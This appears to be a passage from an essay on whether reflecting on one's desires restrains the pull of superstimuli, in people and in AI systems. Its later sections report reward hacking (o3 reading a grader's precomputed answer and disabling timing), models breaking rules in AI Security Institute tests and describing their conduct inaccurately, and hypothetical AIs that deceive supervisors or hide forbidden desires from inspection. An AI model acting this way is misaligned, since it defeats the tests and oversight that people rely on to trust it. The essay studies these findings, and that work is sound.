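He then compares three addicts, all of whom take their drug whenever they crave it. The unwilling addict hates the addiction, tries everything to overcome it, and always fails. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions. All animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton can reason well about how to get the drug, and may have a competing desire to avoid it, but doesn't care which desire it acts on. The rats in the cocaine experiments were wantons, so their restraint did not come from reflection.

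Frankfurt's willing addict poses a difficulty for the objection from human restraint, because people who reflect on a superstimulus may decide that they like wanting it. Frankfurt doesn't require second-order volitions to be moral or even sensible, and he says that people can form them capriciously.

Milder cases of approval are common. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that people often value an appetite as well as what satisfies it. Many would feel uneasy about a future in which they were never hungry and lived on tasteless capsules. Someone who values the enjoyment of food in this way could easily approve of food more enjoyable than anything their ancestors ate.

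It isn't obvious why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. Pomona College's lecture notes on Frankfurt's essay also raise the question of why we should stop at the second order. A smoker might want to lose the craving only to please a spouse, and might also wish they cared less about pleasing the spouse. Frankfurt answers that the series of higher-order desires can end when a person commits to a desire so decisively that no further question seems worth asking. This may well be how people stop reflecting, but a willing addict can commit just as decisively to the desire for the drug.

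Approving of a desire is also different from being able to control it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that the unwilling and the willing addict both lack control but differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are. Self-control is the ability to act on the desire one approves of when other desires compete with it. Reflection therefore produces restraint only in people who disapprove of a craving and have enough self-control to resist it.

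Frankfurt assumes that the addicts in his examples can't resist. People often infer the same about real addicts who relapse, reasoning that if they want to stop and don't, they must be unable to. This inference is old. Heyman (2017) quotes British clergy who said more than four hundred years ago that alcoholism robbed its victims of "all rules of reason". But a person who takes a drug willingly might regret it a few hours later just as sincerely as someone who couldn't resist.

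### Why near temptations win

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks such reversals happen because a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, as in the formula that fitted the rats' choices between cocaine and sweet water, V = A / (1 + kD). A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a drinker whose afternoon choices often go against the plans he made that morning.

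Suppose a drink is worth 6 at the moment of drinking, a clear head the next day is worth 10, and k is 1 with delay measured in days.

| When the drinker compares them | Value of drinking | Value of a clear head |
|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| A day ahead | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| At the bar | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| At the bar, comparing four evenings in a row | 12.50 | 12.83 |

The drinker prefers a clear head until half a day before the drink, and then prefers the drink. The rewards stay the same size, and only the delays change.

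The last row shows how a personal rule can help. If the drinker believes that drinking tonight makes them likely to drink on the following nights too, they have to compare a series of drinks with a series of clear heads. The later evenings are far enough away that the clear heads are worth more than the drinks. In this example, it takes four evenings for the clear heads to be worth more in total.

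The rule works only if the drinker keeps treating tonight as a precedent. Someone who makes an exception for their birthday is back to comparing 6 with 5.

Ainslie calls this kind of willpower resolve. He distinguishes it from suppression, in which people keep a temptation out of mind so that they don't reconsider. He compares resolve to attaching an unpopular measure to a larger bill that other legislators want, and suppression to holding the floor so that opponents can't speak. He thinks suppression takes effort and is unstable, while resolve need not take effort. *Resolve is always effortful* (2021) argues instead that the cases that seem effortless are habits people formed by using resolve in the past.

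Experiments on several species support a curve of this shape, but a steady percentage decline better fits the financial choices of about half of adults. Ainslie suspects that these adults were once impatient children who learned to compensate. Appetite also contributes, since sexual arousal makes people more impatient even about money. But appetite can't be the whole explanation, because people can be just as inconsistent about payments that are months away.

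Disapproval of one's own desires looks less high-minded in Ainslie's account than in Frankfurt's. A week before a drink, the drinker would gladly be rid of the craving. That wish is a second-order desire, but the drinker has it only because a clear head seems worth more than the drink from that distance. On this view, the unwilling addict may judge the craving as anyone would that far ahead.

### How often people resist

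In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) measured how often people disapprove of their desires and what they do about it. They gave handheld devices to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, with an average age of 25. The devices signaled seven times a day for a week, and participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

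The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or something to drink. About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and participants tried to resist 42% of all the desires they reported. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of the rest. If they would otherwise have acted on the resisted desires as often as the others, resistance reduced the share of all desires they acted on from 70% to 48%.

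*Willpower is overrated*, however, notes that resistance succeeded less than half the time in some real-life research. If it succeeded exactly half the time, the same calculation would show a drop from 70% to only about 62%.

Disapproving of a desire had no detectable effect unless people tried to resist it. Participants were less likely to give in when they felt more conflict, but this link almost disappeared once Hofmann and colleagues accounted for resistance. Circumstances also affected how well resistance worked. The rows below come from different statistical estimates, so they don't average out exactly.

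| Situation | Acted on without resistance | Acted on despite resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All desires | 70% | 17% |
| Alone | 82% | 26% |
| With other people | 73% | 18% |
| Heavily drunk | 66% | 55% |

Heavily drunk participants reported more conflict about their desires than sober ones (1.77 versus 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 4). They seem to have kept their judgment and lost their self-control, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Participants were sober about 92% of the time, though, so there were few desires from drunk participants to study.

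The strength of a desire had almost no relation to how much it conflicted with other goals, which suggests that people don't automatically grow suspicious of a stimulus because it is unusually strong. They objected to desires that conflicted with their other goals, so they might not object at all to a superstimulus that conflicts with none, as is nearly the case with diet soda. When people did resist, they gave in to the strongest desires 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weakest.

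People with good self-control tried to resist fewer of their desires (about 35%, compared with 42% for people with poor self-control) and felt less conflict to begin with. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also describes them as having fewer conflicts, but not necessarily as being better at resisting in the moment. They may avoid temptation in advance, for example by not keeping biscuits in the house. If so, counting resisted desires underestimates how much reflection restrains them.

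We can't tell from the study how much of the conflict came from reflection. A person who wants a nap during a meeting may have no opinion about that desire and simply need to stay awake. The supplement to *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) reports that participants tried to resist 61% of desires to sleep but only 44% of desires to eat. Sleep is hardly a superstimulus, and work or study probably explains much of that resistance.

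### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a much stronger temptation, a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. They would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe that everything was real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and the machine offers only the experience of both.

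Satiation can't explain such a refusal, since nobody has used the machine, and competition between pleasures can't either, because the machine could provide all of them in turn. The refusal therefore seems to be good evidence that people judge superstimuli by something other than how they feel, though people might also refuse because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever life they already have.

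Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the scenario. Students imagined learning that, because of a mistake, they had lived their whole lives inside such a machine and could now stay or return to reality. When the story gave no details of their real life, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 87% when they would wake up as a prisoner in a maximum-security jail, and was 50% when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

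That last figure is hard to explain by a love of either reality or pleasure, since leaving would seem to offer plenty of both. Some students may have been reluctant to abandon the friends and family they knew, even simulated ones. But if status quo bias were all that mattered, nearly everyone should have stayed.

Dan Weijers later found that 84% of people rejected Nozick's original experience machine. When he asked about a stranger who had already spent half their life in one, answers were split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found people more willing to take a pill that produced pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine, which suggests that some of the reluctance comes from the tanks and electrodes.

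Many people still choose reality after these corrections, so their preference seems genuine. But it is much less widespread than Nozick supposed, and people who choose reality in a questionnaire don't have to give anything up. De Brigard's results also suggest that people judge a superstimulus more favorably once they think of it as part of their lives.

### The mathematician and the pills

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain produces motives, considered smaller offers of this kind in an online discussion. Another participant had asked why a mathematician would refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. Byrnes guessed that the wish to prove it comes from two innate drives, curiosity and the desire for admiration. He then imagined how the mathematician would answer several offers.

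| Offer | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| A pill that will lead to an important insight and the admiration of people who matter, but not to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes |
| A pill that creates a false memory of having proved it | No |
| A pill that feels just as good, without any insight or admiration | No, because it sounds like cocaine |
| Someone else's secret proof, with full credit for it | Yes for some people, no for others |

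The mathematician accepts the first pill assuming it will help solve some other important problem. The false memory is unattractive because it brings neither a discovery nor admirers. People disagree about the secret proof because many don't enjoy the thought of unearned admiration.

Cocaine is the most important case for superstimuli. Byrnes argues that people judge a plan by how good it seems now, which depends on what has been rewarding in the past. Someone who has never taken cocaine can understand exactly how it acts on the brain and still not want it. If they take it, the reward changes what seems good to them, so they make their next decision about cocaine with different values. Turner used shard theory to give a similar explanation of why most people avoid drugs.

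This fits the soldiers in Vietnam fairly well, because most of them avoided heroin, but most of those who used it developed symptoms of dependence. It also means that reflection protects people best against things they haven't tried. Reflection offers no such protection against sugar, because nearly everyone first tastes it as a small child.

The other participant in the discussion instead concluded from people's refusal of cocaine that evolution must have given us some of our concern for real outcomes, rather than leaving us to learn it. If people learned all their values from reward, he argued, then the better they understood reward, the more they should want it directly. Byrnes replied that a learner comes to want the things that have preceded reward, and needn't want the reward itself. Both could explain why a mathematician would turn down cocaine, so the refusal doesn't settle which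 of them is right.

### Where the judgments come from

Byrnes also has a theory of why people approve of some desires and disown others. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he proposes that people have an innate drive called Approval Reward. Suppose a man is talking to Zoe, whose opinion matters to him. He feels good if she seems pleased with him and bad if she seems displeased. The same reward operates when she is elsewhere and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people.

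Byrnes argues that without Approval Reward, people would approve of whatever they desired. Wanting candy tends to lead to getting it, so anyone who thinks candy is good has reason to think that wanting it is good. Approval Reward lets people feel bad about a desire because they can imagine how it would look to someone who could read their mind. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols.

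This would also give people a quicker reward for restraint than Ainslie's rules do. Byrnes describes someone who is saving for a car and enjoys the saving itself, because they are proud of it and imagine telling their friends. If the drinker at the bar felt pride worth 1.5 in ordering water, abstaining would be worth 6.5 and drinking 6, even without considering the next four evenings.

Approval could in principle become a superstimulus too. Another commenter asked Byrnes what stops people from forming a group and admiring each other endlessly. Byrnes answered that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone whose reactions feel important and uncertain. If Zoe will admire the man whatever he does, he starts taking her for granted and tries to impress somebody else. This resembles satiation with one food, and it may likewise do little to limit how much admiration he seeks in total.

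The claim that, without Approval Reward, people would want to have whatever desires they already have seems too strong. Heroin use can make a person lose their job, and anyone who wants to keep the job has a practical reason to want the craving gone. Ainslie's drinker has a practical reason too, a week before the drink. Approval Reward is more useful for explaining why people disown desires that do them little harm, such as a passing pleasure in a rival's failure.

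The more familiar explanation is that such judgments come from reason. Watson traces this view to Plato, who thought that reason can motivate people by itself, because to judge something good is already to want it. David Hume held that reason only works out what is true and how to get what we already want. Watson agrees with Plato that values and appetites have separate sources. His example is a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with a racquet. The player doesn't weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, because he sees no good in doing it.

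Byrnes would presumably say that the player imagines how appalled people would be. He thinks urges and endorsed desires come from different parts of the brain's reward system. He proposed the theory partly to explain why people don't behave like the ruthless AIs he expects.

The two explanations predict different things when people join a group that admires a superstimulus. If endorsement comes mainly from approval, people who join a circle of heavy drinkers they look up to should come to approve of their own drinking, even if they learn nothing new about alcohol. If it comes mainly from reason, most should go on disapproving unless someone gives them an argument. When other people were already doing the tempting thing, Hofmann's participants tried to resist 28% of the time instead of 38%, but they felt no less conflict about it. This weakly favors reason, because company changed their behavior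 but not their opinion of the desire. However, they may have been imagining the same absent friends whether or not they had company, and Approval Reward would then predict the same result.

The appeal to imagined audiences makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When a commenter brought up a revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret, Byrnes answered that the reward of imagined admiration could outweigh the pain. If the revolutionary had talked, Byrnes could have said that the pain outweighed the admiration.

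A better test would look at people who reason well but care very little what others think of them. Such people could still object to a craving that threatened their health or work. The reason view predicts that they would also disown harmless desires, while Byrnes's hypothesis implies that they would hardly ever do so. Brain research could also help. Byrnes traces Approval Reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that nobody has yet identified. If researchers found them, they could check whether people with reduced activity in these cells still felt hunger and anger as strongly as before but had fewer objections to their own desires.

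## Whether an AI's reflection on its own goals would hold it back

A smoker who disowns a craving for cigarettes judges it by something else they care about, such as their health or their friends' opinion of them. An AI that reflected on its desires would also have to judge them by what it already cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares start from this point in responding to the hope that reflection will restrain an AI. They expect a capable AI to examine its goals and to find and resolve conflicts among them, but they don't expect people to like the result.

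### Judging goals by the goals one already has

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how people revise themselves. Someone who thinks hard about what they want from life may devote themselves to art or to raising a few children. Hardly anyone decides to become a full-time sperm or egg donor, because evolution didn't even make people wish they cared more about spreading their genes. When people tone down the parts of themselves they find ugly, they judge ugliness by human standards. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its developers intended and not want to become that.

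Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a very intelligent AI would not reject its strange goals as silly, though it would have reason to correct its mistaken beliefs. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. If it keeps mispredicting the results of biology experiments, it will want to fix that, because accurate predictions help with nearly any project, including baking cheesecakes. But when it examines its desire for cheesecakes, it finds that the desire leads to more cheesecakes, which is good by its standards. They argue that the AI is no more trapped by its goal than a parent who loves their daughter and has no wish to stop.

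Reflection could also remove good qualities an AI started with. Curiosity makes people investigate things without working out whether the answer will be worth the effort. An AI with a similar impulse might learn to calculate the value of information directly and then discard the impulse as a crude substitute. People value their curiosity for its own sake, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could easily lack that attachment.

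Small accidents might also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. Those people doubt the same thought would have come to them later that week, or had the same effect, if something had interrupted it. An AI that could rewrite itself might magnify such accidents, since each change would affect how it judged the next.

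The cheesecake baker has only one goal, so it has nothing else to judge that goal by. An AI with several drives could disapprove of one of them because of the others. One example is the AI assistant with three shards that could spend its days with simulated grateful users. When it has no copy to do its work, its drives together value a day of ordinary work at 9 and a day in the simulation at 1. Suppose that on one day in ten it becomes absorbed in the simulation before it notices that work is waiting. Ten days are then worth 82. It therefore has a reason to remove its craving for simulated thanks, because it would then work every day, and ten days would be worth 90 by its present standards.

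Once the assistant can use copies, ten days in the simulation are worth 160, and it has a reason to keep and protect the craving. Reflection can therefore strengthen the restraint that competing drives already provide, but it offers no protection when technology has resolved the conflict between those drives. When the assistant does give up the simulation for its work, it is because it already wanted to work.

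### From "need not" to "very likely will not"

The cheesecake example shows that reflection need not lead an AI to human values. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that an AI whose preferences start out alien will "very likely wind up alien". In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, they add that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about caring about it either.

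Both claims depend on where the AI starts. They are hard to dispute if it has no concern for people, but less certain if it starts with a mixture of humane and strange motives, as a model that learned from human writing might. Yudkowsky and Soares think reflection would probably remove the humane motives, but their example of curiosity is an easy case because curiosity is useful mainly as a way to get information, and a better way can replace it.

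Kindness can also be a means to something else, and an AI that is kind only to earn approval may discover that flattery earns more. But if an AI wants people to do well for their own sake, no calculation makes that wish redundant. The AI would also endorse the wish on reflection, because keeping it will let the AI do more for people. An AI that desires cheesecakes would endorse that desire by the same reasoning.

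How long such a wish would last depends on how carefully the AI protects it. If an AI rewrites itself 100 times, with a 1% chance each time of losing its concern for people, the concern has about a 37% chance of surviving. If the AI took enough care to cut the risk to 0.01% per revision, that chance would be about 99%. Whether the AI took that care would depend on how much the concern influenced its reflection. As Soares argued about shards, a motive that is strong in daily life may have little influence during reflection.

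Accidents are awkward support for a confident forecast, because if a passing thought can decide what an AI ends up wanting, nobody can predict the outcome in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that this uncertainty is itself bad news, since few of the possible outcomes are good for people. That answer works if the AI's final goals are something like a random draw from all possible goals, but less well if they stay fairly close to where they started. People's adult philosophies mostly do stay close, and rarely lead them to want superstimuli such as giant cheesecakes, whatever thoughts they happened to have as children.

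Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, and that this is arguably more common among the wisest. They attribute it to motives that people already have. Someone torn between revenge and reconciliation can settle on reconciliation only because they partly want it. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably just be more dangerous. They also describe drug addiction as a series of self-reinforcing changes to oneself, and expect that if people could edit their own brains, some would make similar changes and never reverse them.

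They suggest that the conflict in an AI might be between a drive to inflame users' psychosis and a drive to make things up, with some third strange drive determining which one prevails. If the AI suppressed its drive to inflame psychosis because it disapproved of that drive, it would be showing restraint through reflection, which is all the objection from human restraint requires. The AI would still make things up.

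"Very likely" therefore depends mostly on a claim about what training puts into an AI, and much less on how reflection works. Wang and colleagues offer some support for that claim, since the models' training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found, such as the one for tasks that resemble a model's free writing. But preferring one kind of writing task is very different from being indifferent to human welfare.

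### Byrnes's three kinds of AI

Byrnes expects the effect of reflection on an AI's goals to depend on whether the AI has something like Approval Reward, a drive for approval that he proposes humans have. Without it, an AI would mostly endorse the desires it already had. An AI that wanted to cure cancer, for example, would want to keep that goal until it succeeded, and reflection would only make it pursue the cure more effectively. An AI with something like Approval Reward could turn against its own urges, as people do. It might change even more than people do, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

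Byrnes also mentions that if someone nearby can read minds, merely wanting the wrong thing may bring trouble. Developers who can inspect a model's internal workings can partly read its mind. This could give an AI a reason to get rid of a forbidden desire, but also a reason to hide it.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes considers three kinds of advanced AI. One kind would grow out of language models, and so would have learned largely by imitating people, who have Approval Reward. Current language models show some of the habits that Approval Reward would be expected to produce. Optimists find this encouraging. Pessimists reply that the habits are fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful, an argument that Byrnes says cautious optimists generally find confusing. He takes neither side, because he doesn't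 expect language models to lead to human-level AI. The dispute matters even if he is right, because today's strongest systems are language models.

Byrnes expects advanced AI to be a reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards somewhat as the brain does. He is sure that such an AI would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote it into the reward function. It wouldn't be enough to secretly watch a robot and press a reward button whenever it follows the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would deceive them if that worked better. Nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward as code, and an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Companies might also decide that adding it would put them at a disadvantage.

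The remaining possibility is that the AI is an ideal utility maximizer. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can't fit into this framework under the usual assumptions. A maximizer has no reason to take pride in a desire, since desires matter to it only for the outcomes they bring about.

Current models partly fit each of the first two cases, because developers train them on human writing and then reward them for high scores on tasks. The optimists' hope is more plausible for habits learned from the writing than for those learned from the rewards.

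In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”* (2026), Byrnes illustrates what a reinforcement learner with Approval Reward might be like through the example of Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could probably trick him into giving it by pretending to be honest. But the plan would appall Hugh, and Alex dislikes it as soon as he imagines Hugh's reaction, before he has acted. An AI that judged its plans by imagining its supervisor's reaction might likewise refuse to manipulate the real supervisor. It might also turn down a superstimulus such as simulated applause, as long as the imagined supervisor found it contemptible.

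Byrnes warns that the AI's imagined supervisor is learned and may differ from the real person. The imagined supervisor may also be useless for judging ideas the real person couldn't understand. One commenter asks what would correct the AI if the imagined approval drifted from what is good. Another asks what would happen if copies of an AI cared about each other's approval instead of people's. They might then come to approve of each other's pursuit of a superstimulus, as heavy drinkers might approve of each other's drinking. Byrnes says he has no plan for building such a system and offers the example only as a clue to how one might work.

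### Models that recognize a shortcut and take it anyway

For current models, the closest thing to an everyday temptation is a flaw in a scoring system that lets them get a perfect score without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that several models exploited such flaws. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. The program also disabled the step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

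Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. On another task, METR tried four extra instructions with 20 runs each, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs, though METR suspects the model could detect that the situation was contrived.

An early version of o3 exploited flaws in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR thinks this may be partly because the model could see all of the scoring code in the second set. The 0.7% rate is therefore weak evidence of restraint, just as not using heroin is weak evidence of restraint in people who have never had access to it. People paid to do METR's tasks were much more restrained. METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, although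 a few cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

METR asked o3 what the user intended, and o3 could answer correctly without minding that its behavior differed from that intention. A person on the contraceptive pill could likewise explain that it defeats evolution's target without feeling any conflict. o3's answers therefore aren't evidence that it resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing not to. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploit did fit the user's intention, so it didn't always recognize the problem.

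For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute had models try to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. When asked about it afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. When it did, models sometimes held back after considering whether an action would be cheating, and sometimes went ahead anyway.

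The cases where models held back are the closest thing in these tests to restraint through reflection. They are hard to interpret, since a model may avoid cheating because it disapproves or because it expects to be caught. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more. Newer models still cheat, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated with the same setup.

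### Whether reflection changes a model's preferences

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) looked for signs that a model might abandon good goals after examining them. An AI that works on long projects has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues worried that it might learn to do this so generally that it would also reconsider its highest goals, including helping its developers, and find that it no longer endorsed them.

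One experiment gave language models quadratic equations that they couldn't solve by factoring. The researchers told each model to start by factoring, then interrupted it at intervals to ask whether it should change methods. GPT-4 became more inclined to say yes shortly before it actually switched, so its judgment roughly matched its behavior. The older GPT-3.5-turbo didn't show this pattern.

In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and the researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring a Market to a Smithy, a Smithy to a Village, and a Village to a Market. Someone with these preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked the model whether it wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to across six versions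 of the question, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo.

The results, which Lucassen and colleagues call very preliminary, suggest that more capable models may be more willing to abandon unstable preferences, including ones their developers want them to keep. But a Dominion player values cards as a way of winning, so removing a cycle from its preferences among cards is more like correcting a bad prediction than changing a goal. Even the cheesecake baker would be willing to remove such a cycle. The models also only said what they would change, without having a chance to change it.

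Both of those models are now old. Wang and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent and stronger as models become more capable, which fits the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. But coherence doesn't determine what the preferences are for, and a model can develop coherent preferences in training without reflecting on anything.

### Whether models' stated values predict what they do

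For reflection to restrain a model, its judgments have to affect its behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models and 72 potential donation recipients. They inferred each model's ranking of the recipients from thousands of paired choices, then asked the model in separate conversations to advise a user on where to donate. The ranking implied by the advice matched the first almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation. The models also refused more often when the advice involved recipients they ranked low.

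The preferences had much less influence on how well the models performed tasks. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly win money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relation. The researchers found no effect on longer, multi-step tasks. The strong result for advice is also less impressive than it looks, because recommending a charity is nearly the same task as choosing one.

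Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the effect on effort more thoroughly. They asked seven models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

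| First text in each pair | Second text in each pair | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| Model told it was "world-class" | Model told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work when told to, but the chance of an outcome they ranked high had no reliable effect on how well they worked. This makes it less likely both that such preferences would drive a model to seek out a superstimulus and that its stated ideals would hold it back. The harmful causes did affect the models' work, but Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. That result looks more like the inhibitions Carlsmith hopes for than like a general concern for good outcomes.

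Reflection also requires some self-knowledge, since a model can't reject a tendency it doesn't know it has. When Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, it said it would like a better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of emotion. They put little weight on this answer, noting that language models will also claim to be hungry.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give good reason for that caution. They ran 12 models through nine sets of tests for behavior such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer, exploiting scoring flaws and lying under pressure. They then compared several ways of predicting the situations in which a model would misbehave most.

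| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
| The model's description of AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same prediction about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
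| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself were no more accurate than its statements about AI in general, and other models' statements about themselves predicted its behavior at least as well. Similarity between models doesn't explain this, because in the tests where models had to follow a company's policies over a long task, most of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to each model. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. The three most advanced models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

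Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior covered in training, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they used to act. Keeping a food diary may cause the same problem, since recording what you eat tends to make you eat less. An AI might still learn about itself from an up-to-date record of its behavior, although in this study another model reading the same record made better predictions.

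### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has made endorsement an explicit aim of training. In its constitution, published in January 2026, the company describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and hopes that Claude will scrutinize these values and, after careful reflection, endorse them as its own. This plan relies on the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If a mind uses its existing values to decide how to change itself, a model that starts with good values should keep them. As a further safeguard, Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even if its other values seem to favor undermining it.

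Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview covers whether the company's models endorse the document. According to a summary in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic gave four models the full text and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what it would change and which provision was weakest.

| Model | Result over 25 trials |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Said yes in the opening sentence every time |
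| Claude Opus 4.6 | Consistently endorsed it, after working through tensions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Explicitly endorsed it in 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Explicitly endorsed it in 16% |

The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the models rejected the constitution, since a model can discuss a document at length without saying whether it endorses it. The higher figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic trains its models on the constitution. The constitution says that Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the company got things right, because this training shapes that endorsement. A model that immediately says yes may even have reflected less than Opus 4.6 did in its slower answers.

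Mythos Preview was also one of the models AISI tested, all of which sometimes tried to cheat. When asked about its conduct in those tests, it called one of its actions acceptable and another unacceptable. It may have sincerely disapproved of the second action and taken it anyway, or it may only have learned how people expect a model to talk about cheating.
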